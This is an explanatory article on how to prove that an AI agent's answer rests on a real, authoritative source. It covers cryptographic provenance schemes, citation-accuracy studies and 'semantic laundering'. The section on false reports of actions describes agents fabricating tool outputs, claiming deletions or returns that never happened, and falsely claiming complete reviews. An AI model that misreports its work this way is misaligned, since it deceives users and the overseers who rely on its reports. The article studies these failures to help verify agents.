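# Verifying that an AI agent's answers rest on real, authoritative sources

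## What would an agent have to show to prove that its answer rests on a real source?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as searches and database queries and then writes an answer from the results. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for an outside program or data service, known as a tool call, the agent's ordinary software carries it out and passes the result back to the model. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, formally define an agent as a pair consisting of a core and a list of tools that the core may use. The core turns the transcript so far into some text and a set of tool calls. The agent adds each result to the transcript and repeats the process until the core writes its final answer. The person who asked usually sees only that answer, as a few sentences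 and perhaps a link.

A user may not see when the model makes an error or invents something, or when the host, meaning whoever controls the computer on which the agent runs, cheats. Grigor and colleagues assume a host who may swap the model, alter its inputs, fabricate outputs or show only favorable runs. Evidence that the model didn't invent its answer may be useless if the host is dishonest.

### A warning on a drug label

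Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent whether a patient on oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, may also take gabapentin, a medicine for seizures and nerve pain. The agent replies that the official label for oxycodone tablets warns against the combination, and it links to the label database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator. On the screen, that reply looks the same in all of these cases:

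- the text came from an unofficial copy of the label;
- the text came from an outdated version;
- the agent ran no search, and the model wrote both the sentence and the link from memory;
- the agent fetched the page and the model ignored it;
- the model misread the page;
- the host ran a cheaper model than the one it advertises;
- somebody passed off another agent as the one the pharmacist meant to ask.

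Whether an agent finds a gabapentin warning for oxycodone depends on which label it opens. On 31 July 2025 FDA (2025) told makers of opioid painkillers to add gabapentinoids, the class that contains gabapentin and pregabalin, to their labels' interactions with central nervous system depressants (drugs that slow the brain and, at worst, breathing). FDA announced in a press release that companies had 30 days to submit new text, but in January 2026 *FDA: Revise Opioid Pain Medication Labeling*, in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), still described the changes as not fully implemented. One label file on an FDA server, Redpharm Drug's *Oxycodone Hydrochloride Tablets, USP* (2024), has an interaction table from March 2021. Its examples of depressants include benzodiazepines, muscle relaxants, antipsychotics and alcohol, but no gabapentinoid. Collegium (2025) names both gabapentin and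 pregabalin in its December 2025 safety information for Xtampza ER, a long-acting oxycodone product. An agent that opened Redpharm's table and reported a gabapentin warning in it would misreport its source, even though the medical advice would be sound.

### Seven facts that need separate proof

Each way of going wrong corresponds to a fact that the pharmacist would want to establish.

*Standing* means that the source has the authority to speak on the question. FDA has that authority for American drug labels, but many pages that lack it present their text as official. The unofficial web page *Oxycodone Hydrochloride Tablet* reproduces a label that the company Precision Dose submitted to FDA, and describes the copy as "the official prescribing information". DailyMed, the main public label database, holds the text that companies most recently submitted. According to the National Library of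 Medicine's *DailyMed Overview*, the library does not review that text before publication, and it may differ from the latest FDA-approved version, which is in another database, Drugs@FDA. FDA's *Prescription Drug Labeling Resources* refers readers to both. FDA states on its own online label repository that it has neither altered nor verified the content. A link to "the regulator's database" can therefore lead to either FDA-approved text or text that a company submitted.

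*Authenticity* means that the data came from the named source, unaltered and current. A source's standing does not guarantee this. The FDA has authority over labels, for example, but another website may reprint a label with a line missing, or an agent may quote a 2021 table that a later version has replaced.

*Retrieval* means that the agent's software fetched the data. A working address for an authentic label doesn't prove retrieval, because a model trained on many such addresses can write one without making a tool call.

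*Use* means that the answer depended on the fetched data. An agent can fetch the current label and still answer from what the model learned in training a year earlier. If the model would have written the same sentence after fetching a blank page, its answer did not depend on the label.

*Support* means that the data contains what the answer attributes to it. An answer based on Redpharm Drug's interaction table could easily fail this requirement. The table recommends against oxycodone during treatment with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older class of antidepressants, and for 14 days afterwards. For depressants, it advises prescribers to reserve the combination for patients who lack adequate alternatives. A model that applied the stricter wording to depressants would have used the page but misreported it.

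*Execution* means that the declared model and code produced the answer. A host can quietly substitute a cheaper model whose reply still matches the label word for word. The pharmacist may not notice the substitution on an easy question and may then rely on the service for a hard one because of tests run on a different model.

The last fact is *identity*, meaning that a known party runs the agent and is accountable for it. A stranger who obtains a hospital's agent software can run exactly the declared model and code and present the results as the hospital's. Insiders can impersonate an agent too, and Grigor and colleagues cite a case of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Identity doesn't establish the source's standing, because an agent that a reputable hospital runs under its own name can still take its answer from a patients' forum.

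Use requires retrieval, because an answer cannot depend on data that never arrived. Support requires neither, because a model that never opened the label may remember it correctly. An auditor who finds that the reply agrees with the label has therefore established support, but not where the reply came from. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) draws similar distinctions in a simpler example. If an agent reports three emails from Alice about the deadline, the user is trusting that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that "about the deadline" describes them fairly. Any of these can fail while the others hold.

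### What cryptography can contribute

Most proposals for proving these facts draw on a small stock of techniques, nearly all of them older than AI agents.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one comma gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. If the pharmacist had the hash of the approved label, they could check a copy from anywhere. But a hash doesn't show who computed it, so the pharmacist would still have to get it from someone trustworthy.

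There are two common ways to tie a message to its maker. In a shared-key code, the sender and receiver hold the same secret key *k*. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a tag convinces only people who hold the key and know that they did not make the tag themselves. In a digital signature, the sender keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), but anyone with the public key can check it, so a signature can convince an outsider. Basu's prototype attaches a shared-key code, of the widely used HMAC type, to a record of every tool call. The model has no access to the key, so it cannot forge a record of a search that never took place. The host's software does have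 the key and could forge such a record, so the code gives little assurance to a pharmacist who distrusts the host.

A public key is only a long number, so somebody has to connect it with a name. They do this with a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a certain website or organisation. The signer is a certificate authority, one of a limited number of bodies whose own keys come built into browsers and operating systems. For an ordinary website, the authority checks little beyond whether the applicant controls the web address. The owner of a site that imitates the FDA's at a slightly different address can therefore get a valid certificate.

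Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encrypted connection behind the padlock in a browser, relies on certificates. At the start of a connection, the server uses its certificate and private key to show that it controls the address, and the two sides then agree on temporary shared keys that protect everything sent afterwards. The visitor can be confident that the page came from the server but cannot prove it to anyone else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that TLS does not sign the data it carries, so a visitor who holds the shared key could have forged the whole page. An agent's saved copy of a label, even with the record of its encrypted connection, is therefore not evidence to a third party. Web proofs are meant to fix this by bringing an independent notary into the connection.

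Other techniques verify how an answer was computed. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields a running program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. It can also sign a statement that binds a result to the code that produced it, which a person elsewhere can check against the chip maker's key. The assurance depends on the chip's security, and attackers have broken some of these chips. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else. For example, a company could publish a hash of its model's internal numbers and later prove that the same model produced a given answer to a given question, without disclosing the numbers. Allen and colleagues estimate that the overhead for the largest language models is several orders of magnitude too high to be practical.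 Better hardware will not remove Basu's objection that a model can compute a hallucination correctly, and the proof will still be valid.

Finally, a transparency log is a public record that allows new entries and exposes any attempt to change or delete old ones. Each state of the log has a hash that depends on all the entries so far, so observers who kept an earlier hash can check that the later log still contains the same history. Website certificates already go into such logs, which lets the owner of a web address discover a certificate that an authority issued for it by mistake. If a regulator logged the hash of each label version with its date, a pharmacist could also establish which text was in force last March, which a signature on the text alone would not show.

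### How agents reach tools and each other

A regulator's data often passes through more software on its way to the pharmacist than the answer shows. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A data provider, or anyone else, can set up an MCP server that lists tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software gives the model this list, sends the model's calls to the server, and returns the results to the model.

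BioMCP is a third-party project that lets an agent query openFDA, FDA's service for machine-readable data. A company writes a drug label and sends it to FDA, openFDA changes its format, and BioMCP passes it to the model. BioMCP's *OpenFDA Integration Guide* describes the result as "Official FDA drug product labeling". openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* is much more cautious. It says that the data is updated weekly, and that FDA has not verified the text and it may differ from the approved label. It also says that users should not rely on the service for decisions about medical care. If BioMCP signed its output, the signature would prove what BioMCP sent, but not that it matched what FDA holds.

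Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, connects agents with other agents. Under A2A, an agent's provider writes an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, provider, skills and address. Other agents use these cards to decide where to send a task. The pharmacist's agent might forward the oxycodone question to a drug-information agent at another company and never read a label itself. All seven facts would then need proof for the second agent too, and the first would have to show that it passed on the reply unchanged. Grigor and colleagues point out that A2A attaches credentials to an agent's address and relies on the host being honest.

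### Attesting, verifying and being right

An attestation is a signed statement that something happened or is so. It is easy to make, and it protects nobody until a verifier, which can be a person or a program, checks it. Besides checking that the signature is mathematically valid, the verifier has to know whose key it is, whether the statement concerns this answer or has been reused from an older one, and whether it covers the fact in question. For example, a valid attestation that an agent retrieved a source does not show that the source supports the answer. Cryptography reduces the number of parties the verifier must trust and makes clear who they are, but the verifier still has to trust someone, such as a certificate authority, a chip maker or a notary.

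A successful check also does not make the statement true. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a proof can establish that a forecast of rain in New York came from a particular weather site, but not that it is raining. They add that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. That seems fair for drug labels most of the time, but exceptions are not rare. The 2013 article *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels to support drug safety* found that labels fail to keep up with the science on drug interactions, among other things. *FDA-approved medications that impair human spermatogenesis*, a 2016 review, covered 65 drugs whose DailyMed labels mention effects on sperm production and found that published studies contradicted the label for seven. Two official texts could also both carry valid signatures and still contradict each other. *The Quality and Reliability of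 Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics*, a 2022 review of the European counterpart to the label, cites an analysis of 31 medicines in which more than 60% had critical differences between the original product's text and the generic's.

For example, in August 2024, when Redpharm's oxycodone label file was new, an agent could have met all seven conditions and accurately reported that the label's interaction table did not mention gabapentin. But FDA had already warned in December 2019 that gabapentin can cause serious breathing problems in people who also take opioids.

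## How often do agents' sources fail to support what they say?

A link in an agent's answer will probably lead to a working page on the right subject, but it is much less certain that the page contains what the agent attributed to it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured both for 14 language models in *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave each model a web search tool and research questions from a pool of 130, and told it to write reports with links in the text. An ordinary program then split each report into sentences and matched them with the links. It applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in that passage that had no link of its own.

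Each sentence and its link then went through three tests:

- *Link Works* checks whether the address opens. Missing pages, paywalls and timeouts all count as failures.
- *Relevant Content* uses another language model as a judge. The judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it is on the same topic as the sentence.
- *Fact Check* also uses a model as judge, but for specific facts, numbers and dates. The sentence passes if the page supports it or is consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts it, lacks the information or leaves the judge uncertain.

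For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of sentences that passed Fact Check ranged from 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, practically every link opened and 94% were relevant, yet only 48% of sentences passed. The three open models produced a report with usable links for only 17 to 40% of the questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so these percentages may not hold for today's agents.

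A sentence that fails may still be true. For example, an introductory remark may be checked against the page linked at the end of its paragraph, which may not mention it. The judge can also be wrong. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing between 50 and 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often the reviewers agreed with it. GPT-5.4's gap between relevance and accuracy is probably too large for judge error alone to explain, but small differences between models are harder to trust.

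### Accuracy and the number of searches

More research did not help. Onweller and colleagues ran two of the models again with different limits on the number of tool calls, and recorded the share of sentences that passed Fact Check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
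| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The reported fall of about 42% is the average of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper's explanation is information overload, meaning that a model that has to combine many retrieved passages is more likely to confuse which fact came from which page.

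Overload is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not rule out others. An agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls, which seems early for overload. The paper does not give the number of sentences behind each percentage, so the sudden fall at 150 calls could partly be noise.

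### Links to pages that never existed

Some links fail because the model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten models and research agents gave for 100 questions in Chinese and English. When an address did not open, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3 to 13% of links were invented, depending on the model. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these addresses may once have existed, but Rao and colleagues argue that other errors outweigh this and treat their figures as minimums.

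Research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for simpler models with search. The research agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for the difference, with 13.3% of its links invented. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models.

Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from three models that answered experts' questions in 32 fields. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links to real pages that have since disappeared, so they don't measure how often the models invented links.

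Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small link-checking program and let them correct their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The program does not check whether a live page supports the sentence that cites it, so a corrected answer can still misread its sources.

AI tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which leading legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%. These rates are not comparable with the figures for links, because a tool can cite a real ruling and misstate what the court decided.

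### Invented references in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods, typically citations of cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

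The most recent counts cover only the United States. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, counts 14 decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. In another October post, Vaquill found 1,492 American entries in total, 587 of them involving a lawyer.

These numbers show that invented references reach judges and that judges now often write about them. They can't be turned into a rate, because the database does not include the number of filings prepared with AI. The rise could come from wider use of AI, but also from opponents checking citations more carefully. Charlotin warns that the database does not track the wider universe of fake citations, and that it includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Courts still quote the count. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US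 appeals court, cited Charlotin for 239 American cases involving lawyers.

### False reports of actions

An agent can also misreport its own work. In one run of *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. In another run, GLM 5.3 FlashX met login errors while arranging an Amazon return, made up tool outputs and return numbers, and reported success. Invented tool outputs are especially dangerous because they look like the evidence a careful user would ask for.

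The study closest to the pharmacist's problem tested whether agents accurately report what they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The tasks were feasible because the files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once, and the researchers had not broken any tools. The instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the record of tool calls, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared in the results.

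Even by that generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs, more than a third of all runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Claude Fable 5 made this false claim in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs, whereas Grok-4.6 did so in only 8 of 82 but didn't mention the gap in 54. An agent that has to read one drug label may well do better than one that has to read a whole folder.

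In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had given to developers in real programming sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69% overstated success, so most such claims are probably not about invented actions. One agent, for example, changed some database code but wrongly announced that the change had solved the problem.

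*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had reported, and found 679 false accounts of actions (10.3%) but only 52 misrepresented references (0.8%). These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often each failure occurs across all runs. Users may also notice false accounts of actions more easily, since a missing edit can break a program, while a false citation stays hidden until somebody opens the source.

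Research agents can invent results as well as actions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 study, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the inspected cases.

Invalid tool calls are a separate problem. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for calls in which a coding agent requested something that did not exist, such as a file or software package. They confirmed 9,595 among 120,801 calls, about 8%. The calls came from 4,398 runs selected from a public collection of 80,036. The software typically returned an error, which wastes time but misleads the user only if the agent hides the error when writing its final report.

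Smyth and colleagues could expose false reports because they had a full record of each run. The pharmacist usually has no such record.

### Confidence and guessing

A user without a record may be tempted to judge by tone. But models differ enormously in their readiness to answer when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with questions that test recall of facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as follows:

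incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model answered incorrectly on half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

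Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 58 correctly and 5 incorrectly. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply more of both, roughly 65 correct answers and 17 incorrect ones. A user who sees one confident sentence cannot tell whether it is correct.

The rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so later rates are not directly comparable with those from September. Even when a model rarely guesses, its confidence is not evidence that an answer has a source.

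### What the studies leave unmeasured

Onweller and colleagues test support, using pages they fetched after the agent had finished. Their method would not reveal whether the agent had read an older version of a drug label, so it does not establish authenticity. It also does not establish standing or use, because a sentence can pass Fact Check regardless of who published the page or whether the model relied on it.

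Checking a link can show that an agent didn't retrieve a source, if the address is invented, but it can't prove that the agent did. Smyth and colleagues came closer to proving retrieval because they could see the text the tools had returned. They had also chosen the models and set up the agents themselves, so the agents' identity was not in question. But they still had to trust outside companies to run the models they had chosen, and they reached two of those models through an intermediary, OpenRouter.

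## Who could certify that a source is authoritative?

Suppose the pharmacist's agent has two tools for questions about drug labels. One queries a regulator's database. The other, advertised as a "label expert", passes the question to a second language model, which answers from memory. Typical agent software adds both replies to the transcript as tool results, and the agent writes its answer from them. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this gives the second model's guess unwarranted authority, which they call semantic laundering. *Beyond Hallucination* (2026) uses the same term differently, to mean fluent prose that smooths away anomalies.

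### How a guess becomes an observation

Romanchuk and Bondar start from warrant, meaning whatever justifies a claim. They write the warrant of a claim *P* as a pair:

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩

Here *O* is the set of observations that support *P*, and *I* is the set of rules that lead from those observations to *P*. Warrant grows only when somebody adds an observation or a rule whose correctness is already established, such as a mathematical derivation, so it doesn't grow just because the prose is clearer or the model is more capable.

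A system launders a claim when four conditions hold:

- a claim *P*₁ has weak warrant;
- *P*₁ passes through a boundary, such as a tool call;
- the claim that comes out, *P*₂, has strong warrant;
- nothing along the way added an observation or an established rule.

Taken literally, the last two conditions conflict, because warrant by definition cannot grow without a new observation or rule. The definition makes sense if "strong warrant" means the credit the system gives *P*₂, whether or not the claim deserves it.

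A laundered claim may be true. If the "label expert" guesses that the current label mentions gabapentin, and it does, the pharmacist gets a correct answer that did not come from the label. Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to a problem that the philosopher Edmund Gettier raised in 1963, about beliefs that are justified but true only by luck.

To prevent laundering, Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three classes. An *observer* returns some state of the outside world, as a database query or a sensor does. A *computation* transforms existing observations by fixed rules, for example by sorting them. A *generator* produces new claims, as a language model does, and its output cannot count as an observation. They say that common agent frameworks, including LangChain, do not record which class a tool belongs to.

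### The self-licensing theorem

Their main result is the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing". A system licenses itself when text from its own models helps to decide how firmly it may assert other text from its models. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The agent's claims and the tools' outputs are of the same type, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
2. The software accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
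3. A function gives each claim a status (assertive, conditional or refusal), and text from language models may influence that function.

The theorem states that circular justification is inevitable under these assumptions. In the proof sketch, the agent's model writes a claim *p*₁ and sends it to a tool that wraps a second model, which returns *p*₂. *p*₂ counts as an observation by the second assumption, and it helps set the status of *p*₁ by the third. But *p*₂ is the same type of thing as *p*₁ and came from the same kind of process, so text from one model is being used to justify text from another.

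This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that a system accepts model text as evidence and lets evidence set the status of claims. The proof also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a tool wraps a language model, so it would not apply to an agent whose only tool queries a database. Romanchuk and Bondar grant that their listed assumptions describe the dominant design but are not logically necessary. They also grant that a system can prevent laundering by labelling generator tools and keeping their output out of the observations, so laundering is "inevitable" only in systems that don't do this.

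"Circular" also seems too strong. A second model with different training may catch the first one's mistake, so its agreement is weak evidence. According to a corollary of the theorem, evaluation by language models is structurally unsound when the evaluator and the agent share one type of claim without labels. The judge in Onweller and colleagues' study of citations read the cited page before giving a verdict, and a page can supply a new observation by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition. Its verdict therefore need not be circular, although the corollary would seem to condemn it and the judge may misread the page.

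The theorem also does not show how much harm laundering does. In Romanchuk and Bondar's main code example, no function assigns a status to anything. The software adds the tool's reply to the transcript, and the model reads it and recommends an action. Only experiments can show whether the model then trusts the reply too much. Romanchuk and Bondar ran no experiments, and they say their result cannot be validated statistically.

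### Tools that fit no single class

Labels would easily expose the "label expert". A search tool that returns AI-written summaries is harder to classify, because it is an observer when it finds pages, a computation when it ranks them and a generator when it summarizes them. If a developer labels the whole tool a generator, the agent has to disregard real pages, but if the label is "observer", the agent could treat the summary as evidence. The tool could return the pages and the summary separately, each with its own label, but the developer would then depend on the search company to separate them honestly.

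A companion proposal, *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026), requires software to mark tool output as "inferred" if it contains text from a language model. By default, however, it gives database records and responses from online data services a confidence of 1.0 and the status "strong". A developer who does not know that a data service uses a language model internally will give its guesses the same confidence and status.

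A query to openFDA shows what text the database holds, but not whether gabapentin is dangerous with oxycodone, because people at a drug company wrote that text. SLRV.md's *SLRV Framework (Agent-Level Declaration)*, an unsigned set of rules that developers can paste into an agent's instructions, classes data from databases as observation but documents and human judgments as generation. A drug label in a database fits both classes. The rules also state that "No input is epistemically privileged by source, authority, or channel." A pharmacist could hardly work that way, since pharmacists consult the regulator's label because of the regulator's authority.

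### A certificate for the source

Bondar's next proposal, *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (2026), does give weight to authority. It describes bodies that would certify the standing of data sources, much as today's certificate authorities certify who controls a web address. The proposal, dated 1 March 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF does not endorse it, according to the notice on individual drafts such as Nottingham's unrelated *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (2026). Bondar is the only author and marked the file as an independent submission. The proposal expired on 2 September 2026. The IETF's directory of current drafts contained no renewed version in mid-November, and there is no sign that anyone has built the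 system.

The authorities would certify sources, not content. To certify content, someone would have to decide for every query where each claim begins and ends, put it in a standard form and judge it. Bondar argues that at high volume this judgment becomes a formality, and that the "certified" label would become a new means of laundering. To certify a source, an authority can audit the institution once, when the source registers.

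Each source would have an entry in a registry. The entry contains:

- an identifier and the source's public key;
- its field, such as pharmacology;
- the organisation behind it and the basis of that organisation's authority;
- the dates between which the certificate is valid;
- the authority that issued the certificate, and where to check whether it has since been revoked.

Bondar's sample certificate is for a source called "fda-druginteractions-v3". It names the FDA as the organisation and "Federal regulatory mandate" as the basis. The sample is only an illustration, with placeholders for signatures, and its dates are inconsistent. Bondar requires the audit to come first, but the certificate is valid from 1 January 2026 and the audit is dated 15 January.

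A registered source signs every response it sends to an agent. The signature covers five fields:

signature = Sign(source's private key, H(query || response || timestamp || nonce || agent ID))

H is the hash function SHA-256, and || joins the fields end to end. Each field begins with its own length, so nobody can move text from one field into the next without changing the hash. Because the source signs the query and response together, a dishonest host cannot attach a genuine response to a different question. The timestamp records when the source answered. The nonce, a random number of at least 16 bytes, is new for every query, so nobody can pass off an old response as a new one. The agent ID stops a second agent from presenting the response as its own.

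### The oxycodone question in eight steps

Between the agent and its sources stands a program that Bondar calls the provenance layer. Suppose FDA ran a registered label service and the pharmacist asked about oxycodone and gabapentin. The query would go through these steps:

1. The agent submits a query for the interactions section of the oxycodone label, with a new nonce. The layer records both, along with the agent's ID and the time.
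2. The layer looks up the label service in the registry and checks that its certificate is valid. If not, it rejects the query and logs the reason.
3. The layer forwards the query, agent ID and nonce over an authenticated connection.
4. The label service finds the text, gets the time from a trusted clock, signs the five fields and replies.
5. The layer checks the signature against the public key in the registry. If the check fails, the agent never sees the response.
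6. The layer assembles a warrant certificate from the signed response, the source's certificate and the chain of certificates above it.
7. The layer adds the exchange to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one.
8. The agent receives the label text with its warrant certificate, or a notice of rejection.

The pharmacist could check FDA's signature without trusting the host, but in Basu's prototype the host holds the key that authenticates the record. Bondar's certificate would establish authenticity, and also standing if the reader trusts the authority that audited the source. It would also be good evidence of retrieval, because the source answered a query that carried the agent's ID. But a host that controls the layer could send the query through it and give the model different text. Bondar assumes that the layer works correctly, and the certificate doesn't show that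 the model used the label or read it properly.

The registry entry in the example also leaves out a lot. Bondar's sample source returns a rating (interaction "major", severity "high"), whereas a drug label is prose that somebody would first have to interpret. If FDA registered openFDA instead, the agent would receive the prose. But a certificate citing a federal mandate would give those unverified records more standing than FDA gives them, which comes close to the laundering the scheme was meant to prevent.

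Software in the middle is another difficulty. A signature covers exact bytes, so if BioMCP reformatted a signed response on its way to the agent, the check in step 5 would fail. BioMCP would have to pass on the original as well, or register as a source itself. For a chain of registered sources, Bondar gives the final claim the lowest standing of any source in the chain:

*W*(final) = min(*W*₁, *W*₂, …, *W*ₙ)

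This precaution is sensible, but the draft has no method for measuring standing. Bondar describes warrant as a structured object and "not a scalar", but then sets it to zero for uncertified data and takes the minimum of several values.

### Authorities and levels

A root authority at the top of the system would certify domain authorities, each responsible for certain fields. Its private key would be kept offline in tamper-resistant hardware that no one person can operate alone. In Bondar's example, a health authority certifies the FDA service and PubMed, the main index of medical research, while a legal authority certifies the US federal courts' record system. Source certificates should last no more than a year, and each renewal requires another audit. An authority can revoke a certificate early, but software may rely on a stored copy of its status, so a source could still pass the check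 for up to 24 hours after losing its certificate.

Bondar proposes four levels so that developers can adopt the scheme gradually:

| Level | What it requires | Uses for which Bondar considers it sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| WAL-0 | Nothing | Exploratory research |
| WAL-1 | A log of sources and responses, with signatures optional | General information retrieval |
| WAL-2 | Signed responses from certified sources, which the layer checks | Business intelligence |
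| WAL-3 | All outside data passes through the layer, agents sign their queries, and agents cannot gain credit for their own text | Medical decision support, legal research, financial trading |

The pharmacist's agent would need WAL-3. Developers could reach WAL-1 by themselves with some extra software, but the next two levels depend on the sources.

Bondar expects the cryptography to add less than a millisecond per query and quotes about 70,000 signatures a second for Ed25519, one of the two permitted methods. Neither figure was measured on the proposed system. The expectation that the system's total overhead will be negligible is based on an earlier system for Linux, which recorded data flows across a whole computer with 2.7% overhead.

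Institutions would have to do most of the work. The FDA would have to set up a service that signs every response, protect its key, replace it from time to time, and undergo a yearly audit. Publishers that already sign documents can sign each one once, and web proofs need no cooperation from the source. Neither method provides an outside judgment of the source's standing.

### When an agent reads its own text back

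Signatures also make self-licensing possible. Suppose a hospital registers its database of drug notes as a source and gives its agent permission to edit the notes. The agent writes that gabapentin is safe with oxycodone. When it later queries the database, it gets that sentence back with a valid signature, and the layer issues a warrant certificate. The agent's own guess now carries the hospital's authority, even though every signature is genuine and nobody has attacked the system.

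Bondar's condition for preventing self-licensing is non-interference, which means the agent must not have write access to a registered source, control or operate one, or be able to influence any system that feeds one. Bondar tested the condition with TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the permitted steps between them, and a model checker, a program that explores every state the description allows. With non-interference in force, the checker explored 286 states and found no self-licensing. With write access allowed, it found a counterexample in three steps, where the agent generates a claim, writes it to the source and queries it back.

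The result shows that the loop follows from the design and needs no bug or stolen key. It is weaker evidence about whether the safeguard would work, because the model is very small, with 286 states, and the condition forbids the step the loop depends on. A real hospital would still have to show that its agent has no indirect route into the database.

Bondar offers three remedies:

- *Read-only access.* The agent cannot write to registered sources. Bondar considers this the strongest remedy.
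- *Tracking of origin.* If an agent wrote the data, that agent's queries for it receive zero warrant.
- *An institutional gate.* Text from an agent gains warrant only after a process such as peer review or quality control.

Read-only access would suit the pharmacist's agent, which has no reason to edit drug labels, but not an agent whose job is to update patients' records. Tracking the origin of data would let that agent keep its write access, but Bondar's version of this remedy covers only queries from the agent that wrote the data. A second agent could read the same sentence and receive full institutional credit, even if both agents ran on the same model.

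That gap matters for court records because some filings cite invented cases. If the courts' record system were a registered source, as in Bondar's example, it would correctly sign a copy of such a filing for any agent that requested it. The signature would prove that the filing exists, but the agent might also take it as proof that the cited case exists.

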